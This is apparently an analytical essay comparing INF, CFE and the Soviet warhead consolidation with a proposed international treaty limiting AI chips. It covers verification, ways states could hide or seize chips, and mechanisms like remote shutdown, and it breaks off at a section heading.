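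Before a missile reached the destruction site, the INF Treaty let its owner remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance system. Inspectors therefore watched technicians crush an empty nose section, and neither country had to dismantle any warheads. This was acceptable in a treaty about missiles because a warhead can't reach its target by itself. A similar exception for chips would defeat the purpose, since the processor and its memory are the parts a salvager would want.

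The treaty also allowed each side to put up to 15 missiles in museums and, during the first six months, to destroy up to 100 by launching them. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could collect only the flight data it needed for safety, so that it couldn't use the launches as missile tests.

Because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an American Pershing II carried one, the negotiators set part of the reduction schedule in warheads. By the start of the 29th month, each side's deployed launchers were limited to a capacity of missiles carrying 171 warheads in total, equivalent to 57 SS-20s. A chip treaty that measured cuts in H100-equivalents would similarly account for differences in capability between chips.

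The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20s in May 1991, within the deadline. Over the three years, the United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations, according to the Federation of American Scientists, or about one team for every 14 missiles. At that ratio, a million chips would need more than 70,000 teams, so inspectors would have to rely on a few resident teams and machines that process large batches.

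### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Destroying the existing missiles would have accomplished little if a factory could secretly make more. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk was a particular problem because it had assembled SS-20s and still made SS-25s, which the INF Treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, and their canisters were about the same size and weight. One difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 meters in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters in the SS-25.

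The solution, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, was to station up to 30 American inspectors outside the plant for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but not go in. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors had similar rights to stop, measure and weigh large vehicles at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II rocket motors.

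The Americans could also open eight canisters a year at Votkinsk. If one canister in ten had held an SS-20, eight random openings would have had about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of finding at least one. If one in a hundred had, the chance would have been about 8%. The openings were therefore a useful deterrent, but without the scanner they would have been a weak check.

The Moscow Times (2015) reports that the scanner, CargoScan, was the only part of the verification system behind schedule, and that opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms cited the delay as an example of why nobody could verify peace. Opponents would have a much stronger argument against a chip treaty that depended on unfinished network taps and secure processors, because the INF inspectors could at least measure the railcars and open some canisters while they waited for the scanner.

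INF inspectors kept a permanent watch at only one plant in each country, and they never saw the assembly line at either. They also had no right to search suspicious sites that had never been declared. Each country had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to monitor everywhere else.

### Cutting up tanks

The CFE Treaty limited five kinds of equipment between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. The table shows the ceilings and the holdings each alliance declared when the treaty was signed, using figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*.

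| Equipment | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO holdings | Warsaw Pact holdings | Warsaw Pact excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 0 |

Under the CFE treaty, the Warsaw Pact states had to give up 34,665 pieces of equipment. NATO's members agreed to give up 12,914, more than the treaty required, and most of that equipment had belonged to East Germany.

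Governments exchanged data the day before they signed the CFE treaty and had 90 days to correct it. Ratification took almost two more years. When the treaty came into force provisionally in July 1992, inspectors had 120 days to check the declarations. Countries then had to remove 25% of their excess weapons in the first year, another 35% in the second and the last 40% in the third. The MIRI draft also allows 120 days, but for finding and moving the chips as well as counting them. The CFE countries had exchanged their lists 20 months before their 120 days began.

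The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* gives the procedures for destroying a tank. To destroy one by severing, technicians had to remove the turret, cut the gun barrel within 100 millimeters of the breech, and weld or cut the breech. They also had to cut off one of the pivots that hold the gun and remove pieces of the hull and of the ring on which the turret sits. They could instead blow the tank up, crush it until its hull and turret were each at least 20% narrower, or drop a wrecking ball on it until the hull had cracked in three places. The owner had to present the complete hull, turret and gun, but could salvage nearly everything else.

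Most countries used cutting torches to destroy equipment under the CFE treaty. Poland preferred an eight-ton wrecking ball, which was cheap, but ordinary pads broke under it after three or four drops, so the Poles developed and patented a tougher material. NATO's tests of explosives went badly. In May 1993, the treaty's standing committee approved additional procedures (Joint Consultative Group, 1993). A chip treaty would probably need a similar committee, since nobody has yet tried the methods for destroying chips under inspection.

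Countries could also convert a few vehicles into bulldozers, cranes, fire engines and other civilian machines. Each country could convert 5.7% of its tanks, up to 750, although any country could convert 150 even if that exceeded 5.7%. It had to destroy the gun and cut away part of the armor before converting a tank. The closest equivalent for chips would be hardware altered so that it could run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers don't yet have a trusted way to alter an H100 like this.

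NATO also shifted equipment among its members. The United States had to shed 1,898 tanks when it signed. It gave 1,994 to Greece, Portugal, Spain and Turkey and destroyed 639 old M-47s, according to figures published by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty let donors transfer the duty to destroy equipment along with the tanks, so allies could take newer American tanks and scrap older ones. A chip treaty with a joint ceiling for each alliance could allow similar transfers, and the least useful chips would then be the ones destroyed.

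By November 1995 both groups of countries were under all their ceilings, even though Belarus, Ukraine and Russia hadn't finished their reductions. By May 1996 the members had destroyed or otherwise removed more than 58,000 items. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* puts the eventual total above 72,000. The official history published by the Federation of American Scientists attributes many of the reductions to the end of the Cold War, economic trouble and the transfer of American troops to the Gulf War rather than to the treaty.

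### The equipment beyond the Urals

The worst dispute concerned weapons that the Soviet Union took out of the CFE treaty's zone before the treaty was signed. Between January 1989 and November 1990, it moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals, according to its own declaration, *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Federation of American Scientists, 1991). It put more than half of the tanks in storage and gave the rest to units in the east. The move was legal because the treaty was unfinished, and the Soviet foreign minister had told Washington about it in a letter in October 1990. It still caused an uproar, because the Soviet Union wouldn't have to destroy the tanks it had moved.

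American officials at first calculated that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet declaration, equal to 28% to 56% of everything the Soviet Union had declared. In January 1991 they lowered the figure to 2,000 to 3,000, or about 3% to 4%, after comparing the letter with the declared data and revising their intelligence estimates. Greenblatt's guess that intelligence agencies can count a rival's chips to within 5% is therefore not absurd. But the analysts' first estimate was far off even though they were counting tanks, which satellites can photograph, and had the Soviet Union's own figures to help them.

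The Soviet military also shrank its declaration by transferring three army divisions to the naval infantry, setting up coastal defense units, and arguing that the treaty didn't cover the navy. This exempted 933 tanks, among other equipment. The number of Soviet units and sites that inspectors could visit had also fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, partly because some units no longer had any weapons limited by the treaty. This total determined how many inspections a country had to accept, so removing all the limited weapons from a unit also lowered the number of inspections. If a chip treaty set inspection quotas the same way, a government could lower its quota by keeping chips out of small declared sites.

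According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Bush refused to send the CFE treaty to the Senate until the dispute was resolved. In June 1991 Moscow agreed to count the naval equipment under the treaty's limits. It also pledged to destroy or convert another 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved there. The second pledge was only politically binding, and NATO had no right to inspect the work. Moscow instead promised to leave enough evidence in the open to be visible by satellite.

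Russia missed the deadline. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Misses Another CFE Deadline* reports that Russia had destroyed 1,264 tanks, 685 armored vehicles and 3,453 artillery pieces by then, a little over a third of the total. A Russian general blamed the cost and said weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless. In 1996 the other members agreed to a new deadline of 2000 and a rule that Russia would display weather-damaged tanks with their hatches and engine covers open. Russia announced in June 2003 that it had finished destroying the tanks, and NATO confirmed this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

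The pledge was probably better than nothing, since Russia did eventually destroy the tanks, but it would be a poor model for chips. A satellite can't see whether a chip works, and chips kept in a dry warehouse wouldn't rust into scrap the way tanks left in a field do.

A chip treaty would create the same incentive, and chips are easier to move than tanks. Plan A already assumes that China would start diverting chips a year before a deal. A company could also move its chips to a country outside the agreement, as the Soviet army moved its tanks beyond the Urals. Negotiators could reduce the advantage of moving chips early by setting the baseline at a date before the talks began and reconstructing it from sales records. Governments would then have to account for every chip that had left since that date. The CFE negotiators had Soviet data from 1988, but the treaty's limits applied only to equipment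 still in the zone.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

INF inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. At Magna they stopped only vehicles above a certain size, a rule that would be useless for chips. Missiles also need launchers, trained crews and test flights to remain useful, and the INF Treaty required the destruction of launchers and even training missiles, so a hidden SS-20 would have lost much of its value over time. A hidden AI cluster needs only electricity, cooling and a few engineers, and better algorithms could make it more valuable.

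Chips are easier to identify than missiles once inspectors have them. The inspectors at Votkinsk could open only eight missile canisters a year. They had to check the rest from outside with measurements and scans, looking for a 20-centimeter difference in the length of one stage. Chip inspectors could test the chips they receive. A cheat could hide chips from inspectors more easily than missiles because chips are smaller, but would find it harder to pass off fakes.

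The permissible error is also much smaller for chips than for tanks. The CFE Treaty let countries count equipment lost in accidents toward their reductions, up to 1.5% of their holdings, and any tanks this rule might have hidden were too few for an invasion. The same allowance for chips might let a country with a million H100s hide 15,000 of them, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in less than a day.

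State ownership made the older treaties easier to carry out. The American missiles belonged to the Army and the Air Force, which destroyed them on orders, and the Soviet state owned its missiles. The plant at Magna was a partial exception because a private company, Hercules, owned it, but Hercules was making weapons for the government. Most American AI chips, by contrast, belong to companies that bought them to make money, and those companies could sue, lobby or move the hardware abroad.

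Unclear ownership also caused trouble under the CFE Treaty. When the Soviet Union collapsed, eight successor states had to divide its equipment and the obligation to destroy some of it. Their declarations in December 1992 fell 1,789 tanks and 819 armored vehicles short of the original Soviet obligation. Militias held some of the missing equipment, and some was broken-down hardware that departing Russian troops had left and nobody wanted to claim. Chip ownership becomes unclear in a similar way, on a smaller scale, when a company goes bankrupt or resells its servers without good records.

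Since TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading chips, inspectors at a few factories could monitor new chips much as American inspectors monitored missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. In 1988 every SS-20 was at one of fewer than 150 listed military sites and plants, whereas dealers and cloud companies have spread millions of chips across many countries.

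Sellers can also redesign a product so that it falls outside a rule's definition. According to a Senate report published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union converted thousands of armored carriers into versions that the CFE Treaty did not count, which negotiators called "look-alikes". NVIDIA similarly developed the H20 in response to an American rule about chip speed, although it made a weaker product, while the Soviet army changed the role of vehicles it already had.

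The two treaties correspond to different chip proposals. Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry resembles the INF Treaty, because under a complete ban any working AI chip outside custody is evidence of a violation. Greenblatt's proportional cut resembles the CFE Treaty, under which finding a tank proved nothing unless inspectors knew how many others there were. A ban is easier to check at any one site, but owners lose far more and a hidden stock is more dangerous. The MIRI draft falls between the two, because it lets states keep large stocks but makes any covered cluster found outside a declared facility after the deadline a violation in itself.

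### How both treaties ended

The inspectors' right to stay at Votkinsk ran out in 2001. The United States raised concerns about Russian violations of the INF Treaty from at least 2013, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. In February 2019 Washington gave formal notice that it was leaving, citing Russian noncompliance, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty lapsed on August 2, 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

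Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and completed its withdrawal in November 2023, as European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023) reports. NATO's members suspended their participation a month later, more than a year and a half into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

The missiles and tanks that inspectors watched being cut up stayed destroyed, but the alleged INF violation involved a new missile that Russia developed afterwards. Developing a missile takes years, so the INF Treaty affected the missile balance for some time after the destruction ended. Chipmakers working at their recent pace, however, could replace half of the world's AI chips in about five months. If inspectors stopped watching the factories while a chip treaty still limited production, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, the benefit of destroying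 the old chips could disappear within a year.

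## The removal of Soviet nuclear weapons to Russia after 1991

The return of Soviet nuclear warheads to Russia is the best precedent for moving dangerous items to fewer, better-guarded places, whereas the INF and CFE treaties were mainly about destroying weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and five years later Russia had all of them.

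### What was where

When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, 3,429 of its strategic warheads, the ones for long-range missiles and bombers, were outside Russia. This count comes from *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016), published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified government documents. Pifer, one of the American negotiators, lists the missiles and bombers in the table in *The Trilateral Process* (2011). The number of warheads per missile comes from *Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995), a chronology.

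| State | Long-range missiles | Warheads on the missiles | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19, 46 SS-24 | 1,240 | 44 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 | 1,040 | 40 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 | 81 | 0 |

Ukraine's bombers had another 672 warheads on cruise missiles, which brought its strategic total to about 1,900, more than Britain, France and China combined. Ukraine also had about 2,500 shorter-range (tactical) warheads by Pifer's count, though other estimates go up to 4,000.

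### The tactical weapons leave first

On December 30, 1991, the leaders of 11 former Soviet republics agreed that the tactical weapons in Ukraine would be dismantled by July 1, 1992, and the strategic ones by the end of 1994. By February about half of the tactical warheads had left Ukraine. On March 12 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped the transfers because he had no guarantee that Russia was dismantling what it received. The US secretary of state, James Baker, hinted that American aid depended on the weapons being moved. Within a month Ukraine gave up its demand for international supervision, and Russia agreed to let Ukrainians monitor the dismantling.

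A retired Ukrainian intelligence chief recalls in *‘The Russians Worked Fast’* that the removal paused for two weeks after his service submitted a report opposing it, then resumed without explanation. Russian crews loaded warheads around the clock. On May 6 President Kravchuk told reporters in Washington that about half the weapons had left Ukraine. The next day he said that all of them had, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet. Pifer thinks either the defense ministry had failed to inform him or Russia had removed the weapons without telling the Ukrainians.

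Ukraine gave up its tactical nuclear weapons before anyone had agreed on payment for the uranium inside, and its diplomats spent the next two years trying to get some. A country that let its AI chips leave before settling the terms would have the same trouble getting paid.

### Who held the weapons and who could use them

Deciding what to do with the strategic weapons took much longer. In Lisbon on May 23, 1992, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a protocol that made the four former Soviet states parties to START I, the 1991 treaty reducing strategic weapons. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. In an accompanying letter, Ukrainian President Leonid Kravchuk promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine within seven years, much later than the earlier deadline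 of the end of 1994.

In the meantime the weapons were supposed to be under a joint command of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. The Russian president would decide on their use in agreement with the leaders of the other three states. This arrangement lasted about 18 months. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), an official history of the American aid program, reports that the joint commander resigned in June 1993, and that Russia refused to name a successor and said it would object if another state named one. Since every decision had to be unanimous, the post stayed vacant, and day-to-day control passed in practice to the Russian military. A joint American and Chinese body in charge of monitored chips could collapse in the same way if either government could block appointments, so a treaty would need a rule for who takes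 over when a post is vacant.

Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons, but through officers whose loyalty was uncertain. Until the autumn of 1993, American officials assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the storage bunkers in Ukraine. Then Ukrainian officials told them that the only Russian military personnel in the country belonged to the Black Sea Fleet. Ukrainian forces guarded the bunkers and manned the launch posts and bombers, as Russian officials confirmed. But Harahan reports that most officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which operated the missiles, had not sworn loyalty to Ukraine. When the defense minister forced them to choose in January 1994, about 900 of them, or 40%, chose to serve in Russia.

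Accounts of who could launch the missiles also differ. Pifer writes that both governments said a launch needed orders from both Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president, and that Kravchuk once showed visitors an envelope that he said contained the codes. Harahan writes that launch authority remained in Moscow. American officials thought Ukraine might be able to gain independent control, but they considered Russian warnings about this exaggerated.

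As a precaution, Russia removed the firing devices from warheads in the bunkers, according to a Ukrainian official whom Pifer interviewed. In May 1993 Russia said it had also removed the flight codes from all air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases, according to an American chronology published by the National Security Archive. The closest equivalent for chips would be Plan A's "continue" messages, without which new chips would stop working. Existing chips don't need these messages, so a host government that seized them could use them.

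The warheads also needed care that Ukraine couldn't easily provide. They had a service life of 10 to 15 years, and some of their ingredients decayed. In 1993 a depot at Pervomaysk held 240 warheads, about five times its normal capacity. The 43rd Rocket Army's commander, Vladimir Mikhtyuk, said that Russia had refused to send technicians, parts or money. In November a Russian team warned that poor storage could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russia had an interest in that conclusion, but Mikhtyuk had been telling his own government much the same. A government storing AI chips would face no such pressure, so it could wait longer if it didn't want to hand them over.

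### The bargain

In September 1993, a week after Russia's state gas company cut supplies to Ukraine by 25%, Kravchuk met Russian President Boris Yeltsin at Massandra in Crimea. Kravchuk agreed to send all the warheads to Russia within two years of ratification and to sell Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet in return for the cancellation of $2.5 billion in energy debts. Russia would pay for the warheads with nuclear fuel. The deal collapsed almost immediately because of criticism in Ukraine and a dispute over whether it covered all the weapons. In November the Ukrainian parliament ratified START I on the condition that Ukraine would eliminate only 36% of its launchers and 42% of its warheads.

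The Clinton administration, which had hoped Russia and Ukraine would reach a deal by themselves, took over much of the negotiating. On January 14, 1994, Clinton, Kravchuk and Yeltsin signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia and receive reactor fuel, security assurances and American help with dismantling. In the first stage, lasting 10 months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would supply fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Russia's atomic ministry was short of cash, so the United States advanced it $60 million. Kravchuk gave the final deadline, June 1, 1996, only in a private letter, because he expected trouble at home if it became public.

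In another private letter, Yeltsin promised to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the tactical weapons. In February 1994, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on a debt reduction of $400 million to $520 million. Harahan puts total debt relief as high as $2.5 billion, but Pifer connects that figure with the failed sale of the fleet, so the smaller estimate is safer to use.

Ukraine's negotiators had also sought legally binding security guarantees from the United States, without success, according to Ukrainian foreign ministry documents described in the Wilson Center's *Security for Disarmament*. American officials offered only "assurances", because a binding treaty would have needed the Senate's approval. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both "guarantee" and "assurance", so the American delegation read a statement into the record that the word meant "assurance" wherever it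 appeared.

The leaders of the United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine signed these assurances in Budapest on December 5, 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT. The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The memorandum provided only for consultation in the case of other breaches.

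Ukraine received less money than it had asked for. Its officials put the cost of dismantling missiles, cleaning up bases and housing displaced officers at more than $2.5 billion, and the United States initially pledged $175 million. A White House fact sheet reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* says that the commitments had grown to almost $400 million by April 1996. The Wilson Center puts American spending at $630 million from 1994 to 2004, about a quarter of the Ukrainian estimate. Some of the American money paid for apartments, because Ukrainian law required the state to house retiring officers and the missile bases couldn't close until it did. A treaty that closed data centers would have side costs like these, besides the cost of paying owners for their chips.

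### Trains, guards and depots

The warheads traveled by rail. Crews first separated them from the missile, lifted them out of the silo and took them to the missile division's depot. The 12th Main Directorate of the Russian General Staff supplied the trains and was responsible for the warheads on the journey. The first train left Ukraine at the end of February 1994. Officers of the directorate commanded it, and the Kirovograd special military brigade guarded it. The warheads went to a dismantling plant in Russia, and the uranium and plutonium from dismantled warheads normally went to closed nuclear cities for storage.

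By the end of 1994, Ukraine had shipped 675 warheads, more than three times the 200 that the Trilateral Statement required in the first ten months. Its last two trains left on May 31, 1996, one day before the secret deadline. It shipped an average of about 70 strategic warheads a month over 27 months, with a few short delays and a last-minute argument about debt. Belarus and Kazakhstan had started earlier. By the end of 1994, Belarus had sent 45 of its missiles to Russia, and Kazakhstan had removed 44 of its SS-18s and sent away all its bombers. Kazakhstan's last warheads left in April 1995 and Belarus's in November 1996.

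Moving the warheads took a little over two years, and negotiating the move took about as long. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to move their small clusters, including the time needed to find them, whereas the warheads' owners already knew where all the warheads were. The clusters are much easier to handle than warheads but are in many more places.

The 12th Main Directorate considered transport the weakest point in the custody of nuclear weapons, and its commander, Yevgeny Maslin, asked for American help with it. The United States funded that help through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn-Lugar after the senators who created it in 1991. An initial agreement provided up to $5 million for armored blankets to protect warhead containers from fire and bullets. A second provided about $10 million of emergency equipment, including radiation detectors and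 cutting tools. Another $20 million was for fire detectors, insulation and intrusion sensors in 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars. Russia shipped one of its railcars to a laboratory in New Mexico so engineers could design kits to fit it.

Together these three agreements cost about $35 million at most, a small sum given the danger of losing a warhead. Not all of the help arrived in time. A Russian factory was installing the railcar kits until April 1996, one month before the last train left Ukraine, and Harahan says only that some of the American equipment was apparently used on those journeys. A consolidation of AI chips would need its sealed crates, escorts and guarded warehouses before the first shipment, so governments would have to arrange them while still negotiating.

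The aid continued long after the warheads reached Russia because they still had to be guarded. The Soviet Union had more than 500 storage sites for warheads and nuclear materials, and in the late 1990s Russia planned to cut that number to about 100, which required more shipments. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the program, counts over 600 secured warhead shipments and 24 upgraded storage sites. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the four states received $8.79 billion from the program between 1991 and 2012. Most of that money paid for work that would have no equivalent for chips, such as cutting up submarines.

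### How little the outside world could check

No international inspectors accompanied the warheads or watched their destruction. The February 1994 agreement let Ukrainian experts monitor the dismantling in Russia, which the Russian military considered almost unprecedented. Russian specialists did not want to discuss the details in front of Americans. The United States therefore relied on reports from Moscow and Kyiv that the shipments were on schedule. START inspectors checked missiles, silos and bombers, but not what happened to the warheads. The fuel deliveries did not prove destruction either, since Russia could have made the fuel from other uranium.

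The United States could accept weak verification mainly because it wanted only one nuclear power to emerge from the Soviet collapse. Moving the warheads to Russia met that goal even if nobody dismantled them. In a US–Chinese chip treaty, each side would care a great deal about what the other did with its chips, so both would need much better evidence.

### The assurances fail

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and supported a war in eastern Ukraine, then launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. These actions broke the promises it had made in the Budapest Memorandum. The memorandum had no penalties for a breach, and Russia could veto any action by the Security Council.

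Ukraine had permanently given up its warheads in exchange for promises that Russia could break at any time, though it kept the fuel, debt relief and American aid. START also let Ukraine count missiles as eliminated if it transferred them, and in the late 1990s Russia acquired a number of Ukraine's SS-19 missiles and strategic bombers, usually by reducing Ukraine's debts.

This is the strongest historical argument against gathering dangerous assets in one state's hands. The MIRI draft partly avoids the problem because the United States and China would keep their chips on their own territory, under each other's inspection. But a small country that had too few chips to justify a monitored site and sent them to an American or Chinese one would have only a promise that it could still use them. It could ask for a site run by several countries, or send the chips in batches and receive computing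 time for each batch before sending the next. The Trilateral Statement used similar staged exchanges, which worked for the fuel but could not work for security assurances, because future restraint cannot be delivered in stages.

### Whether Ukraine had an alternative

The invasion revived an old argument about whether Ukraine should have kept some of the weapons. Pifer thinks it could not have afforded to. Shortly after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army spent a day explaining to Ukrainian officials what an independent nuclear force would require. They listed a launch-control system, a way to maintain and replace aging warheads, a source of tritium and a way to be confident in warheads that Ukraine couldn't test. The officials concluded that this would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. Keeping the weapons would also have damaged relations with the United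 States and Europe when Ukraine badly needed their help. The National Security Archive (2019) likewise argues that Ukrainians nostalgic for nuclear status overlook these drawbacks.

Others reject the idea that disarmament was inevitable. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief*, which draws on American, British, German and UN archives, argues that the records contradict the common beliefs that Ukraine lacked the technical means to operate the weapons and that they would have done little for its security. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) recounts that in 1993 Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, urged Kravchuk to keep at least one nuclear missile as a deterrent. Some officials in the first Bush administration also saw a Ukrainian arsenal as useful protection against a resurgent Russia, but Baker's view prevailed.

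The technical objection is probably the weaker part of Pifer's case. Ukraine had built the SS-24 missiles, and Pifer accepts that it had the expertise to maintain a missile force. Replacing the warheads would have been much harder, and Ukraine could not have afforded it. From June to December 1993, Ukrainian prices rose by at least 50% a month, and the country depended on Russian gas that it couldn't pay for. Keeping even a few missiles would have lost Ukraine the deal, since both Washington and Moscow insisted on complete removal.

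Ukraine probably had a better chance of getting better terms than of keeping a lasting arsenal. It might have held back the tactical weapons until it had a firmer security commitment, or made the last shipments conditional on one. But neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a binding treaty, and it's far from clear that the Senate would have approved one.

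## Seizure of the monitored chips by the host state

A host government that decided to keep the monitored chips could expel the inspectors, remove the cameras and take over a working cluster with its power, cooling and staff. Nobody could make Russia return the Soviet warheads once it had them, and the chips would be just as hard to recover, even if they had never left the country. A treaty that gathers chips in a few places might therefore give the host government the computing capacity that the treaty is supposed to deny it.

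### How quickly a seized site could train a model

One hundred thousand H100s running at half their rated 8-bit speed perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. They would reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under three hours. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest runs by 2025, would take them 58 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other sites.

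| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small site | 10,000 | 28 hours | 19 months |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 3.5 hours | 10 weeks |
| Example site | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 11 minutes | 4 days |

Crossing the lower limit would not be dangerous in itself, since dozens of existing models already exceed it. The time needed to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a better guide to how long a government would need to build a frontier model, though it leaves out failed runs and experiments. But the government could write the code and collect the data before it expelled anyone. It could also use existing models for AI research on the first day, which requires no training.

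The host state could also seize chips at more than one site. If China holds about 8% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, it has 1.6 million. If perfectly linked, these could complete the larger run in less than four days. Real connections between distant sites would make the run slower, and how much slower depends on progress in distributed training.

### How quickly other governments could respond

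A seizure would be easy to notice, because the camera feeds would stop and the inspectors would call home. Under the MIRI draft's dispute procedure, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten seemed too slow for AI, and they say even five may be too long. In five days, 100,000 chips could perform 43 times the permitted number of operations, and Colossus 2 could finish the larger run. A challenge inspection would be no quicker. The executive council must agree to it unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data center. If the council does call for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site.

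These procedures suit ambiguous cases better than they suit an open expulsion. For emergencies, Article XII lets any member act alone on credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence. That member's options include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The treaty would therefore not delay a response, but a government would still have to decide whether to act.

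North Korea shows how long that can take. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze plutonium production at Yongbyon and left about 8,000 used fuel rods there under IAEA seals and cameras. In December 2002 it broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed to have served nearly all of it during an earlier attempt to leave in 1993. Later in 2003 it said it had finished extracting the plutonium, which was probably enough for several bombs, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. Scher and colleagues point out that the resulting UN sanctions did not stop the program.

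The monitoring worked, in that the IAEA knew about the breach within days and everyone knew where the rods were. Other governments then had months to stop the extraction and almost four years to act before the test. They didn't attack, partly because a war could have devastated South Korea. Between the inspectors' departure and the test, 100,000 H100s could have completed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP more than 20 times. The case is a warning against relying on a response nobody has prepared, especially if the host is the United States or China, which would be far more dangerous to attack than North Korea was in 2003.

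The draft's withdrawal rules also look optimistic. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but a government that wanted the chips for a breakout would presumably ignore both requirements.

### Making a seized site less useful

The MIRI draft sets no maximum size for a site. A cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents would lengthen the larger run at any one site from two months to 19 months. But China's 1.6 million H100-equivalents would then need 160 sites, and the world's stock at the end of 2025 would need 2,000, each with inspectors and equipment. A host government could still seize all its sites on the same day and try to link them. If it succeeded, its opponents would, in China's case, have to disable 160 sites instead of one or two. A cap would therefore help more against a rogue company or a local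 commander than against a national government.

Inspectors could instead remove the fast switches and cables that turn a building full of servers into a training cluster, and store these parts abroad. The site could still serve many customers without them. Scher and colleagues would already allow limits on the connections between chips.

The length of the delay would depend on whether the host had secretly stockpiled replacements. If each of 100,000 chips needed three cables, and each cable took a technician ten minutes to install and test, the work would take 50,000 hours, or ten days for 500 technicians working ten-hour shifts. Ten days is much longer than three hours, and it might be enough for a government that had already decided how to respond. If the host had no spare switches, it would have to buy or make tens of thousands of parts, which could take months. A treaty would therefore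 have to track networking equipment as well as chips. The measure would not stop the host from running existing models for research, and it would become less effective as developers learned to train over slower connections.

Devices that switch the chips off could work faster. The draft would let the executive council deactivate chips remotely if compliance can't be verified, but proactive council decisions need consensus, so a host with a seat could veto the shutdown of its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention a design without this problem, in which American and Chinese officials install "mutual killswitches" and either side can permanently shut off the other's clusters. They left it out of their draft, which relies on minimal deterrence.

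A host that controlled the building could cut the line that carries the shutdown command. Chips that need regular permission to keep running are safer against this, because cutting the line stops them. Plan A's "continue" messages work this way, and Scher and colleagues describe a similar system of hardware locks that several countries would have to renew. But these locks would be for new chips, and a host could secretly break them before it expelled anyone.

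### Sites abroad and mutual destruction

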